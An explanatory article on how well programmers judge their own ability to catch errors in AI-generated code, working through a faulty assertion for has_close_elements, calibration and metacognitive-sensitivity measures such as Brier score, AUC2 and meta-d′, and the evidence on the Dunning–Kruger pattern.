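# How well people judge their own ability to catch errors in AI-generated code, and whether explaining the code helps

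## Reviewing AI-generated code and judging one's own ability to do it

In code review, a reviewer, usually someone other than the author, reads a proposed change to a program before it joins the shared codebase. The reviewer looks for defects, then approves the change, asks for corrections or rejects it. Large language models, AI systems that produce text and code from written instructions, now write much of the code that people review. Reviewers of this code also have to judge their own ability to catch errors, because they need some idea of how often they miss them to decide sensibly whether to skip a test or do without a second opinion. Psychologists call this kind of thinking about one's own thinking metacognition. They have studied it for decades, mostly in memory and learning and only recently in programming.

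### A faulty check that looks right

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, describe a developer who needs a function called `has_close_elements`. It takes a list of numbers and a threshold, and it should return True if any two numbers in the list lie closer together than the threshold. The developer also wants an assertion, which is a line that checks the function's answer and raises an error if the answer is wrong. A language model supplies one. With `x` and `y` standing for the two numbers under comparison, it amounts to this:

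```
assert not ret or any(abs(x - y) < threshold
                      for x in numbers for y in numbers if x != y)
```

`ret` is the function's return value. The line requires that either the function returned False or the list contains two unequal numbers whose difference is below the threshold.

The condition at the end, `if x != y` (x is not equal to y), looks routine but excludes too many pairs. A loop that pairs every entry in a list with every entry also pairs each one with itself, at a distance of zero, so without some exclusion nearly every list would seem to contain a close pair. Programmers normally exclude these self-pairings by position, skipping a pair if both members are at the same place in the list. The model's line compares values instead, so it drops the self-pairings but also drops any two separate entries that are equal.

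For the list 2.0, 2.0, 9.0 and a threshold of 0.5, a correct function returns True because the first two entries are zero apart. The assertion skips that pair and finds only gaps of 7.0, so it raises an error even though the answer is correct. On lists without repeats, such as 1.0, 2.8, 3.0, the assertion accepts True whenever that is the correct answer, so a reviewer who tries one or two such lists will see nothing wrong. The model's own version also used `i` and `j`, which programmers conventionally use for positions, so a quick reader may well assume that the code compares positions.

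A function that returned False for every list would also pass, because `not ret` is true whenever the function returns False, and Python then checks nothing more.

A current model would probably not make this mistake in such a small function, and the example is useful mainly because it is short enough to examine in full. Although the function is short, only 17.6% of the participants who judged an incorrect assertion for it in Kaufman and Murali's experiment recognised the assertion as incorrect. Kaufman and Murali do not specify whether that assertion was this exact line.

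### Finding faults, doubting a verdict, knowing one's record

A reviewer who approves the assertion after reading it and working through one list has failed at detection. The usual measure of detection is the catch rate, the share of defects in the reviewed code that the reviewer detects. It needs to be read alongside false alarms, which are pieces of sound code that the reviewer calls defective, because anyone can catch every defect by calling all the code defective.

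Item confidence is a separate measure of how sure the reviewer feels about this particular approval. One programmer, asked by Kaufman and Murali to think aloud, expressed it as "I can't think of how I'm not right." Item confidence is useful to the extent that it is lower for wrong verdicts than for right ones. A reviewer who felt uneasy about `if x != y` but approved it anyway would at least know which line to recheck.

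Reviewers also have a global self-estimate, which is a general view of their own record, such as "I find about three quarters of the defects". It need not follow from the item confidences, because a person can form it from years of experience or a good reputation without considering any particular verdict.

A person can be good at reviewing AI-generated code but bad at judging how well they do it, or the reverse, as an invented example shows. Ana, Ben and Carla each review twenty functions. An experimenter has put a known fault, called a seeded defect, in ten of the functions to measure the share of defects each reviewer catches.

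| Reviewer | Defects caught | Defects the reviewer believes they caught | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 80% | 80% |
| Ben | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% | 80% |
| Carla | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90% | 55% |

Ana reviews well but doesn't know it. Ben knows he misses most of the defects, but he doesn't know which of his approvals are wrong. Carla misses as many as Ben. Her doubts are about the functions she got wrong, but when someone asks her afterwards for a total, she gives twice the true number.

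### What depends on the self-estimate

Ben knows his record, so he has good reason to test everything he approves or pass it all to a colleague. Carla could get most of the same protection with less work by testing only the functions that made her hesitate, but she believes she catches eight defects in ten, so she may not bother. Ana's error is safer than Carla's, though it means her colleagues spend time on code that she has already reviewed competently.

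Overestimating how many defects one catches can lead a reviewer to skip a test worth running. Suppose 20 of every 100 changes contain a defect, and a reviewer who never raises a false alarm believes she catches 75% of them. She expects to approve 85 changes, 5 of them faulty (about 6%). If she actually catches 40%, she approves 92 changes, 12 of them faulty (about 13%). Suppose also that a thorough test takes 30 minutes and exposes any remaining defect, while a defect that slips through takes 300 minutes to repair. By her estimate, testing an approved change saves an average of about 18 minutes of repairs, so she reasonably skips the test. At her real catch rate, it saves about 39 minutes, so she should have run it.

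Decisions like this now come up constantly. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models had written more than 80% of the code it was merging into its codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. An AI developer is not a typical employer of programmers, but reviewers are under strain elsewhere too. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms to study the adoption of coding assistants and of AI agents, which carry out longer programming tasks on their own. With agents, review became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent a larger share of changes back for revision. A second reviewer's time is therefore scarce, and whoever decides when to ask for it needs a fair idea of what the first reviewer is likely to have missed.

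Automation takes over part of code review. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) describes a team that combines automated checks, AI reviews and human approval according to risk. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. That is a substantial share for one tool, but it leaves most of those bugs for tests and people to catch.

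Many programmers have no such layers. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 written accounts from a 2025 survey of researchers who program, most of them at American universities. Each respondent described, from memory, one recent task and how they had decided that the AI's output was acceptable. Respondents reported running the code in 52.8% of the accounts, using automated tests in 3%, and having another person review the output in 2%. The figure for automated tests may be somewhat low, because "I tested it" was counted as running the code unless the account clearly mentioned a test suite. Even so, the final check in most of these tasks was one person's judgment of the output.

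O'Brien and colleagues also asked respondents how confident they were in their ability to evaluate the tool's output during normal work, which is close to a global self-estimate, though on a five-point scale. Their answers were not reliably associated with the checks they reported, and were more strongly associated with confidence in the tool and confidence in doing the task unaided. One possible explanation is that people don't base their confidence on how carefully they check. Another is that they choose their checks by habit and by the task, whatever their confidence. If so, a more accurate self-estimate would not by itself lead to more testing. The arithmetic above shows how reviewers should use a self-estimate, but they may not use it that way.

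### Monitoring and control

Psychologists commonly divide metacognition into monitoring and control. Monitoring is assessing one's own knowledge and performance, such as by noticing confusion, sensing a gap in an explanation or rating one's confidence. Control is acting on that assessment, such as by rereading a function, running a test or asking for help. O'Brien and colleagues cite work by Tankelevitch and colleagues that treats deciding when and how thoroughly to check AI output as a metacognitive demand on the user. That decision requires control as much as monitoring. Carla is monitoring well when she doubts particular functions, but her control fails if she approves them without testing them.

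Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that AI assistance removes an obstacle that helped programmers notice when they didn't understand code. A programmer working unaided on unfamiliar code has to understand it to make progress. Someone reviewing an AI-written change that has already passed the automated tests can approve it in the sincere but mistaken belief that they understand it. The reviewer then has to rely more on other judgements, among which Spinellis lists confidence in a verdict ("I'm 95% sure this code is correct") and ease of processing, where a change feels easy and the reader concludes that they have probably understood it. Ease is a poor guide to `has_close_elements` because its faulty condition is also its most familiar-looking part.

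Spinellis argues from general psychology and reports no measurements of reviewers. The old obstacle was also weaker than it sounds, since programmers have always managed to get code working without fully understanding it. But the loss Spinellis describes fits how some teams now work. According to the Claude Code team, nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase (InfoQ, *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code*, 2026). A reviewer on such a team can't rely on a colleague who knows the whole system to notice gaps in the reviewer's understanding.

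### Explaining the code in one's own words

One possible remedy is to require reviewers to explain how the code works before they judge it. This is a form of self-explanation, which means putting into one's own words how or why something works. A supplied explanation is written by the AI or another person and only read by the reviewer, such as the comments that language models routinely attach to their code.

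An explanation supplied with the assertion above might read, "Checks that when the function returns True, two different numbers in the list are closer than the threshold." A reader can accept this without deciding whether "two different numbers" means two entries or two unequal values, and the assertion's error lies entirely in that ambiguity. Kaufman and Murali showed participants some assertions with AI-written comments of varying quality and others with no comment, and found that the comments did not improve accuracy overall.

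A reviewer who has to explain the line must say something about `if x != y`. They might write, "It skips pairs where the two values are the same," and then wonder about a list that contains 2.0 twice, which exposes the defect. They might instead realise that they can't say why the condition is there, and become less confident without finding anything wrong. Or they might write, "It stops a number from being compared with itself." That explanation is fluent and roughly describes what the line was meant to do, but it is wrong about what the line does, and the reviewer could easily become more confident after writing it. We can't tell from the definition of self-explanation which of these outcomes is typical.

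Prompting reviewers to explain the code may bring their estimated catch rates closer to their real ones, either by changing their estimates or by helping them catch more defects. Suppose a reviewer catches 45% of defects but believes she catches 75%, an error of 30 percentage points, and that after a session with explanation prompts the error falls to 5 points. She may still catch 45% and now estimate 50%, or she may still estimate 75% and now catch 70%. Catching more defects improves the code directly, whereas a more accurate estimate improves it only if she acts on it by testing more or bringing in someone else.

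A general loss of confidence could also be mistaken for better self-knowledge. If explaining code lowers everyone's estimate by 25 percentage points, a group made up mostly of overconfident reviewers will look better calibrated on average. But a reviewer who catches 80% of defects and used to estimate 75% will now estimate 50%, which is much less accurate. Distinguishing better self-knowledge from a general loss of confidence requires each reviewer's catch rate and self-estimate, with and without the prompt to explain the code. No known experiment has tested the effect of explaining AI-generated code by collecting both measures from people reviewing it, so for now the answer has to come from related research.

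## How to score a reviewer's self-assessment

To score a self-assessment, an experimenter needs to know which verdicts were right and how sure the reviewer was of each. The calculations in this section use an invented reviewer, Dora, who judges 20 functions, 10 of them defective. She catches 5 of the defective functions and accepts 7 of the sound ones, so she raises 3 false alarms and gets 12 of her 20 verdicts right. After each verdict, she states the probability that it is right, always either 90% or 60%.

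| Dora's confidence | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Proportion right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 3 | 70% |
| 60% | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| All verdicts | 12 | 8 | 60% |

Dora's accuracy is close to that of real programmers. The 86 participants in Kaufman and Murali's experiment correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, compared with 70% and 50% for Dora.

### Bias

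Bias is average confidence minus the proportion of verdicts that are right. Dora's average confidence is 0.75 and her accuracy is 0.60:

```
bias = 0.75 - 0.60 = +0.15
```

Dora is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Because bias compares two averages, large errors can cancel out. A reviewer who said 90% on ten verdicts and got five right, then said 50% on ten more and got nine right, would have a bias of zero despite being less accurate when more confident. The table therefore shows Dora's calibration at each confidence level. She is overconfident by 20 points when she says 90% and by 10 when she says 60%.

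Subtracting accuracy from confidence only works if confidence is a probability. Kaufman and Murali's participants rated their confidence from 0 to 5 and averaged about 4. That average can't be treated as 80% and compared with their overall accuracy, which was in the low 60s, because the scale doesn't tie ratings to probabilities. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain that a rating of 4 means little outside its experiment, while a stated probability of 0.7 can be checked against how often the person is right. The better evidence of overconfidence in Kaufman and Murali's data is that accuracy was 25 points lower on incorrect assertions than on correct ones, while confidence was about the same.

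### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability that a verdict is right and the outcome, which is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. When Dora states 90%, a right verdict scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81. At 60%, the scores are 0.16 and 0.36.

```
Brier = (7×0.01 + 3×0.81 + 5×0.16 + 5×0.36) / 20
      = 5.10 / 20
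      = 0.255
```

This is a poor score. Dora would have got 0.250 by saying 50% every time and 0.240 by saying 60% every time, so taking her ratings at face value is slightly worse than having no ratings.

A standard way of splitting the score, which Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, set out and extend, shows what went wrong:

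```
Brier = uncertainty + reliability - resolution

uncertainty = 0.60 × 0.40                         = 0.240
reliability = ½(0.90 - 0.70)² + ½(0.60 - 0.50)²   = 0.025
resolution  = ½(0.70 - 0.60)² + ½(0.50 - 0.60)²   = 0.010

0.240 + 0.025 - 0.010 = 0.255
```

Uncertainty depends only on how often the reviewer is right. Reliability measures how far each stated probability is from the proportion of verdicts she got right at that level. The name is confusing because a high value is bad, and Merkle and Hartman suggest "miscalibration" instead. Resolution measures how far the proportion right at each level is from her overall 60%, and a high value is good. Each level has a weight of one half because it covers half her verdicts.

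So Dora's ratings contain some information about which verdicts are right, but she loses more by overstating her confidence than she gains from that information. If she said 70% wherever she now says 90%, and 50% wherever she now says 60%, her score would improve to 0.230, even though she would know no more about which of her approvals were wrong.

The Brier score is awkward for comparing reviewers because its uncertainty term depends on each reviewer's own accuracy, whereas a weather forecaster's depends on the weather. A reviewer who gets 90% of verdicts right and says 90% every time has a resolution of zero, yet she scores 0.09, far better than Dora. Merkle and Hartman also caution that splitting the score requires grouping the probabilities into bins, that the split gives biased estimates of the values a large sample would show, and that it is often hard to say whether a difference in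 a component is large. Dora used only two values, so binning hers is easy. If reviewers moved a slider from 0 to 100, the analyst would have to choose the bins.

### Telling right verdicts from wrong ones

Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their right verdicts from their wrong ones, regardless of how high that confidence is overall. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) describe an extreme case in which a participant reports 100% confidence after every correct response and 99% after every incorrect one. This participant has perfect sensitivity, since the ratings separate every correct response from every incorrect one, but terrible calibration.

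One common measure of sensitivity is the area under the type-2 receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC2. "Type 1" refers to the judgment about the code and "type 2" to the judgment about that judgment. To draw the curve, the analyst picks a confidence level as a cutoff, counts every rating at or above it as "confident", and works out how often the reviewer was confident when right and how often when wrong. With a cutoff of 90%, Dora was confident in 7 of 12 right judgments and 3 of 8 wrong ones. Each cutoff gives one point on the curve. Dora used only two confidence levels, so the curve has only one point between the corners of the plot.

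The area has a simpler meaning than its construction suggests. Pick one of Dora's right verdicts and one of her wrong ones at random. The area is the chance that the right verdict has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. There are 12 × 8 = 96 such pairs:

```
right verdict rated higher:   7×5       = 35
wrong verdict rated higher:   5×3       = 15
tied:                         7×3 + 5×5 = 46

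AUC2 = (35 + 46/2) / 96 = 58/96 ≈ 0.60
```

A value of 0.5 means that confidence does not help distinguish correct judgments from incorrect ones, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. Dora scores slightly above 0.5.

The gamma correlation, long popular in memory research, uses the same pairs but throws away the ties:

```
gamma = (35 - 15) / (35 + 15) = 0.40
```

Gamma runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation. It discards tied pairs, here 46 of the 96, which can make a reviewer's self-assessment look much better than it is. Suppose Dora had said 90% on every verdict except one, where she gave a lower figure and was wrong. Every untied pair would then count in her favor and gamma would be 1.0, although she would have given no warning about her other seven errors. Her AUC2 would be 0.56.

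Both measures ignore the level of confidence completely. Dora could take 30 points off every rating and neither would move.

Sensitivity is how much more confident reviewers are when their verdicts are right than when they are wrong. Kaufman and Murali's finding of similar confidence on correct and incorrect assertions is a different comparison, because reviewers can misjudge either kind of assertion. If their participants had felt 80% sure whenever they were right and 60% sure whenever they were wrong, that would have been quite good self-knowledge. Yet with their actual accuracy, their average confidence would have been about 75% on correct assertions and 70% on incorrect ones. Similar averages are therefore weak evidence that programmers cannot tell their good verdicts from their bad ones.

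### Skill, and what a perfect self-monitor could know

A more serious problem with AUC2 and gamma is that both rise with the reviewer's skill. Signal detection theory, a model psychologists first used to study perception, explains why and provides a way to correct for it.

In the model, reading a function gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that it is defective, expressed as a single number. The numbers for correct functions form a bell curve, and those for defective functions form a second bell curve with the same width but a higher average. The curves overlap because some correct code looks suspicious and some defective code looks fine. The reviewer sets a cut-off and calls every function above it defective.

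Two numbers then describe the verdicts. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"), and it measures how well the reviewer can tell defective code from sound code. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the centres. Both come from the catch rate and the false-alarm rate by way of z, the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve:

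```
d′ = z(catch rate) - z(false-alarm rate)
   = z(0.50) - z(0.30) = 0 - (-0.52) = 0.52

c  = -½ [z(0.50) + z(0.30)] = +0.26
```

A positive criterion means Dora leans towards accepting code. If she moved her cut-off to the midpoint, she would catch about 60% of the defects instead of 50%, but her false alarms would rise from 30% to about 40% and her d′ would stay at 0.52. Kaufman and Murali's overall percentages, treated as if one person had produced them, give a d′ of about 0.6 and a criterion of about 0.3.

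In this model, a perfect self-monitor is someone whose confidence depends on how far the evidence lies from the cut-off. If d′ is zero, the two curves coincide and every right verdict is luck. Even a perfect self-monitor can't then tell right verdicts from errors, because the evidence behind them is the same. As d′ grows, right verdicts come increasingly from strong evidence, and errors come mostly from evidence near the cut-off, where confidence is low. Confidence therefore separates right verdicts from errors better as d′ grows, even though the self-monitoring is equally good throughout.

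The model gives the following values for perfect self-monitors with a cut-off at the midpoint and finely graded confidence.

| d′ | Verdicts right | AUC2 of a perfect self-monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.58 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |

A team that compares senior and junior reviewers on AUC2 alone might conclude that the seniors have more insight into their own errors, when they are only better at finding defects.

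Computing meta-d′ amounts to reading this table from right to left. Meta-d′ is the d′ that a perfect self-monitor would need to produce the reviewer's confidence ratings. A reviewer with an AUC2 of 0.66 has a meta-d′ of about 1. (In practice, software fits the full pattern of ratings and accounts for the reviewer's criterion instead of looking up a single area.) Meta-d′ and d′ are in the same units, so dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives metacognitive efficiency, the share of the available information that reaches the confidence ratings. For a reviewer with a meta-d′ of 1, the ratio is 1 if her d′ is also 1, but 0.5 if her d′ is 2, which means her confidence ratings leave out much of the information her verdicts used. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, used this ratio to ask whether people who do poorly on reasoning puzzles are also poor self-monitors.

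*metasignal*, a software package for computing these measures (Ranjan, Makwana and colleagues, 2026), includes a worked example with a known answer. The example simulates 800 two-choice decisions by a participant whose confidence comes directly from the strength of the evidence for each decision, so the true ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 1. The package returns a d′ of 1.929, a meta-d′ of 1.841 and a ratio of 0.955.

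Dora's own ratio would be above 1. Suppose she gave her 90% ratings to half of the functions she called defective and half of those she accepted. A perfect self-monitor with her d′ and criterion who did the same would have an AUC2 of about 0.56, and hers is 0.60. A reviewer can do better than "perfect" if they get more information after the verdict, for example if they click "approve" and then remember that lists can contain duplicates. But with only 20 verdicts, chance is the more likely explanation. If Dora had swapped the ratings on two verdicts, giving 60% to a right one she rated 90% and 90% to a wrong one she rated 60%, her AUC2 would be exactly 0.50 and her gamma zero.

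Efficiency is also a poor measure of how useful a reviewer's doubts are. A reviewer who does barely better than guessing can have a ratio of 1 and still be almost unable to tell which approvals to recheck. A team deciding which approvals to test needs sensitivity, whether it comes from skill or self-monitoring. The ratio is useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a training method changed self-monitoring or only skill.

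### How dependable the measures are

For years, researchers chose among these measures mostly on theoretical grounds. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 of them on six large data sets from two-choice perceptual tasks, such as deciding whether a grid contains more X's or O's.

He first tested whether the 17 measures worked by making the confidence ratings less accurate. In a small share of trials, he lowered confidence by one point if the answer was right and raised it by one point if it was wrong. All 17 measures fell. In one data set, average meta-d′ fell from 1.14 to 0.98 when he altered 2% of trials, and to 0.72 when he altered 6%.

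The dependence on skill was as strong as theory predicted. Between the hardest and easiest conditions, AUC2 rose by 2.3 standard deviations, meta-d′ by 2.5 and gamma by almost 3. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ fell by about 0.2, which means it slightly overcorrected for skill. Some researchers prefer to subtract d′ from meta-d′ instead of dividing, but this overcorrected by about 0.6, and Rahnev advises against using it to control for skill.

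A general tendency towards high or low confidence affects these scores more than expected. Fleming and Lau had recommended AUC2 and meta-d′ partly because it should not affect them. When Rahnev recoded real ratings to make them higher or lower overall, both measures rose with confidence by about half a standard deviation, the ratio rose by about a quarter, and gamma fell by slightly more than half. If explaining code makes reviewers less confident in general, some of these scores could therefore shift a little without any change in what the reviewers know about their errors.

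Sample size is the largest practical obstacle. Rahnev scored each person's odd and even trials separately and correlated the two sets of scores. The average correlation was 0.86 with 100 trials and 0.42 with 50. An earlier analysis by Guggenmos found a correlation of only about 0.7 for the ratio, even with 400 to 600 trials. Rahnev attributes that result to data sets that mixed different conditions.

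Scores from different days agreed much less. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement, the ratio reached 0.23 with 100 trials and 0.42 with 400, while average confidence stayed above 0.86 however few trials were used. People seem to have a stable level of confidence that a day's testing measures well, but their efficiency either varies from day to day or is very hard to measure. These figures come from one data set of 70 people, but *Measurement of metacognition of emotional dimensions* reports a similar result for a quite different task. Its participants judged pleasantness and arousal in two sessions, and the agreement for AUC2 was 0.48 and 0.59, with wide margins of error.

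Low agreement between days is mainly a problem for ranking people. An experiment that compares the same reviewers under two conditions can still use a measure that ranks them poorly, if it collects enough verdicts from each reviewer. Rahnev recommends at least 100 trials per person for such comparisons and 400 for studies of individual differences.

Those numbers are hard to reach in code review. Kaufman and Murali gave each participant ten assertions in a session of 45 to 60 minutes, because people in a pilot study began to lose attention after ten. At that pace, 100 judgments would take a working day and 400 would take most of a working week. Servajean and Servajean, whose participants were language models, collected at least 10,000 judgments from each model on each task.

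The difficulty of the work also affects the ratio, which becomes unstable when d′ is small because it divides by a number near zero. Rahnev suggests aiming for a d′ above 1, or about 69% accuracy, and he excluded anyone below 60%. Dora's accuracy is exactly 60%, and the average participant in Kaufman and Murali's experiment was barely above that. Rahnev also advises using a single level of difficulty, because mixing easy and hard items inflates the scores. A reviewer who is sure about short functions and doubtful about long ones will appear to have insight into her own reasoning, when she may only have noticed how long the functions were. Knowing that is still useful in practice, but it is easier to gain than the insight the ratio is supposed to measure.

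All of Rahnev's data come from perception tasks. He expects the results to carry over to other kinds of judgment, and code review is unlikely to give less noisy measurements than counting letters. A study of ordinary size can measure bias, but usually can't give a reliable efficiency score for each reviewer.

### One number for the whole job

Dora also estimates that she catches 80% of defects overall. She actually catches 50%, so her global self-estimate is 30 percentage points too high.

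This is twice her bias of 15 points, partly because bias covers all 20 verdicts, including the sound functions she rightly accepted, while the global estimate covers only the defects. But Dora's estimate is also inconsistent with her own confidence ratings. She called 8 functions defective, and if she gave half of those verdicts 90% confidence and half 60%, she should expect 6 of the 8 to be truly defective. If her confidence in the 12 functions she accepted was split the same way, she should expect 3 of them to be defective. Her ratings therefore imply that she caught 6 of 9 defects, or 67%, rather than the 80% she claims.

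Some studies collect both a confidence rating for each item and an overall estimate of performance. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) had 246 people solve 20 law-school admission problems with ChatGPT's help. Participants rated their confidence after each problem and estimated their total score at the end. On average, they overestimated the total by about 4 problems.

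A single global estimate can't show why it is wrong. Fleming and Lau point out that a large gap between estimated and actual performance may come from a reluctance to rate oneself poorly or from a real lack of awareness of how one performed. An accurate estimate is no easier to interpret, since it may reflect good insight or a lucky guess, as McIntosh and colleagues note.

Dora's 30-point gap can shrink in three ways.

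The reviewer's estimate may fall to 50% because she has learned her own record, or because she has had a discouraging afternoon and would have said 50% whatever her record was.

Dora's catch rate may rise to 65% while she still estimates it at 80%, which leaves a gap of 15 points. Even that improvement needs checking against her false alarms, because with her present d′ of 0.52 she could reach 65% just by calling more code defective, which would raise her false-alarm rate from 30% to about 44%. The improvement could also be luck. A reviewer whose true catch rate is 65% will catch five or fewer defects out of ten about a quarter of the time, so a test with ten seeded defects can't reliably show whether her catch rate has changed.

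Finally, estimates may come to track actual differences in performance. This only shows up across several reviewers, or across several sets of code on which one reviewer does better or worse. Suppose Dora has two colleagues, one who catches 30% of defects and one who catches 70%, and all three begin by claiming to catch 80%.

| | Catches | Claims at first | After everyone drops 30 points | After estimates follow performance |
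|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker colleague | 30% | 80% | 50% | 35% |
| Dora | 50% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Stronger colleague | 70% | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Average gap | | +30 | 0 | 0 |
| Average size of error | | 30 | 13 | 3 |

Lowering everyone's estimate by 30 points removes the average gap and cuts the average size of the individual errors by more than half. But when all three people say 50%, a manager can't tell whose approvals need a second look. She could use the estimates in the last column to decide. Of the three changes, only this one clearly reflects better self-knowledge.

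Estimates can also rise and fall with performance but still be too high. If the three reviewers claimed 60%, 80% and 100%, they would rank themselves in the correct order, but the average gap would still be 30 points. A study therefore has to report both the average gap and how closely estimates track performance, because either can improve without the other.

Something like the uniform drop happens in real experiments, but in people's confidence about individual items rather than in their global estimates. *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* reports two experiments with 518 adults, about half of whom learned after every trial whether they had been right. Feedback improved the overall calibration of their confidence, but even after seven days of training it had no effect on their sensitivity to the images or their ability to tell when they were wrong.

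Feedback can also make people less confident in their correct judgments. *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* compared 34 residents who received feedback on their diagnoses with 35 who did not. The residents were somewhat overconfident on average, and feedback didn't reliably change that. In an exploratory analysis, though, the feedback group was more underconfident about the cases it had diagnosed correctly, while the groups did not detectably differ on the cases they had got wrong. A code reviewer who reacted to feedback this way would spend her extra tests on code that was already correct.

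## Why the least skilled seem the most overconfident

Dora and her two colleagues all claimed to catch 80% of defects, but the weakest of the three was 50 points too high and the strongest only 10. Psychologists have found in many kinds of test that the people with the lowest scores overestimate themselves the most. This finding is called the "Dunning–Kruger pattern" here, because "Dunning–Kruger effect" can also mean one explanation of it. Since all three made the same claim, the weakest had a larger error only because she catches fewer defects, and not, as the popular explanation has it, because incompetent people are too incompetent to notice. Researchers have argued for more than twenty years about how much of the real pattern arises in this way.

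### Four studies at Cornell

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, gave Cornell undergraduates tests of humour, logic or grammar and then asked them how they had done. In one of the logic studies, 45 students answered 20 questions from a guide to the law-school admission test. They then estimated their percentile rank among their classmates in reasoning ability and on the test, and how many questions they had got right. Kruger and Dunning sorted the students into quarters by score.

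| | Bottom quarter | Top quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Actual percentile on the test | 12 | 86 |
| Own estimate of percentile, reasoning ability | 68 | 74 |
| Own estimate of percentile, test | 62 | 68 |
| Questions right, out of 20 | 9.6 | 16.9 |
| Own estimate of questions right | 14.2 | 14.0 |

The weakest and strongest students gave similar estimates of how many questions they had answered correctly. The size of the weakest students' error depends on the scale. They overestimated their test percentile by 50 points, but their share of correct answers by only 23 percentage points. The other tests gave similar results. In the humour study, which compared students' ratings of jokes with those of professional comedians, students in the bottom quarter ranked at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 58th.

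Kruger and Dunning explained this as a "dual burden". In some fields, the knowledge needed to do a task is also the knowledge needed to judge whether one has done it well. A person who doesn't know a rule of grammar breaks it and can't see the mistake. A reviewer who doesn't realise that `x != y` excludes equal values from different positions will miss the defect in `has_close_elements` and have no reason to doubt their verdict. Kruger and Dunning did not expect this to happen in every field. People know that they can't translate Slovenian proverbs because they have no idea where to begin, and bad golfers can see that their shots go astray.

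Several weeks after the grammar test, students who had scored in the top and bottom quarters also graded five classmates' papers. The grades the top quarter gave correlated 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the bottom quarter. After seeing the other papers, the top quarter raised their estimates of their own rank, but the bottom quarter didn't lower theirs. Weak reviewers might similarly learn little about their own ability from reading a better colleague's reviews.

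In the last study, 140 students attempted ten logic puzzles called Wason selection tasks. One puzzle shows four cards, marked A, 7, B and 4, and a rule that a card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other. The solver must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule. The answer is A and 4, because a vowel behind the 4 would break the rule, but many people choose A and 7. The bottom quarter of students solved an average of 0.3 puzzles and believed they had solved 5.5. Half the students then spent about ten minutes learning how to solve such puzzles, and everyone reviewed their own answers. In the bottom quarter, trained students lowered their estimates from 5.3 to 1.0, while untrained students raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

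The training result is good evidence that people who learn the right method can recognise their old mistakes, but weaker evidence that low scorers are bad at monitoring themselves. Kruger and Dunning measured self-monitoring by counting how many of the ten answers a student correctly marked as right or wrong, and untrained students in the bottom quarter averaged 3.5. But anyone who gets all ten wrong and believes that six are right must score exactly 4. For these students, the score mostly measures the same overestimate, so it can't do much to explain it.

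### The same pattern without a special blind spot

Suppose everyone estimates their percentile by the same rule:

```
estimate = 65 + 0.2 × (true percentile - 50)
```

An average person estimates their rank at 65, and someone who truly ranks 10 points higher gives an estimate 2 points higher, a slope of 0.2. The rule makes everyone's self-estimate equally insensitive to their true rank, without assuming that unskilled people have any extra difficulty judging themselves. The table shows the resulting errors and how they change if the 65 becomes 50 or the slope becomes 1.

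| Quarter | Average true percentile | Estimate | Error | Error with 50 instead of 65 | Error with 1 instead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 57.5 | +45 | +30 | +15 |
| Second | 37.5 | 62.5 | +25 | +10 | +15 |
| Third | 62.5 | 67.5 | +5 | −10 | +15 |
| Top | 87.5 | 72.5 | −15 | −30 | +15 |

The bottom quarter's error of 45 points is almost the same as the 46 points in the humour study.

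The 65 represents the better-than-average tendency, which is that most people rate themselves above the middle of their group on many tasks, though the average percentile has to be about 50. The 0.2 produces regression to the mean. When two measures are imperfectly correlated, people who are extreme on one are, on average, less extreme on the other. *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect* (McIntosh and Della Sala, 2022) illustrates this with height and weight. People in the shortest quarter of a population rank higher for weight than for height, on average, even if every measurement is exact, and no one looks for a psychological explanation of that pattern.

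Kruger and Dunning anticipated the objection about regression. They replied that regression alone should make the top and bottom quarters about equally wrong, whereas their bottom quarter's error was nearly four times as large. That is a fair reply to regression alone, which gives errors of +30 and −30 in the table. Adding optimism changes the errors to +45 and −15, a ratio of three to one, and changing the 65 to 68 makes the ratio exactly four to one.

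Krueger and Mueller (2002) made this argument in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, based on their own replication. (Krueger is not the Kruger of the original paper.) When they statistically removed either regression or the better-than-average tendency, the asymmetry between low and high scorers disappeared. They also tested several variables that might have linked low scores to poor self-estimates, and found no evidence that any did.

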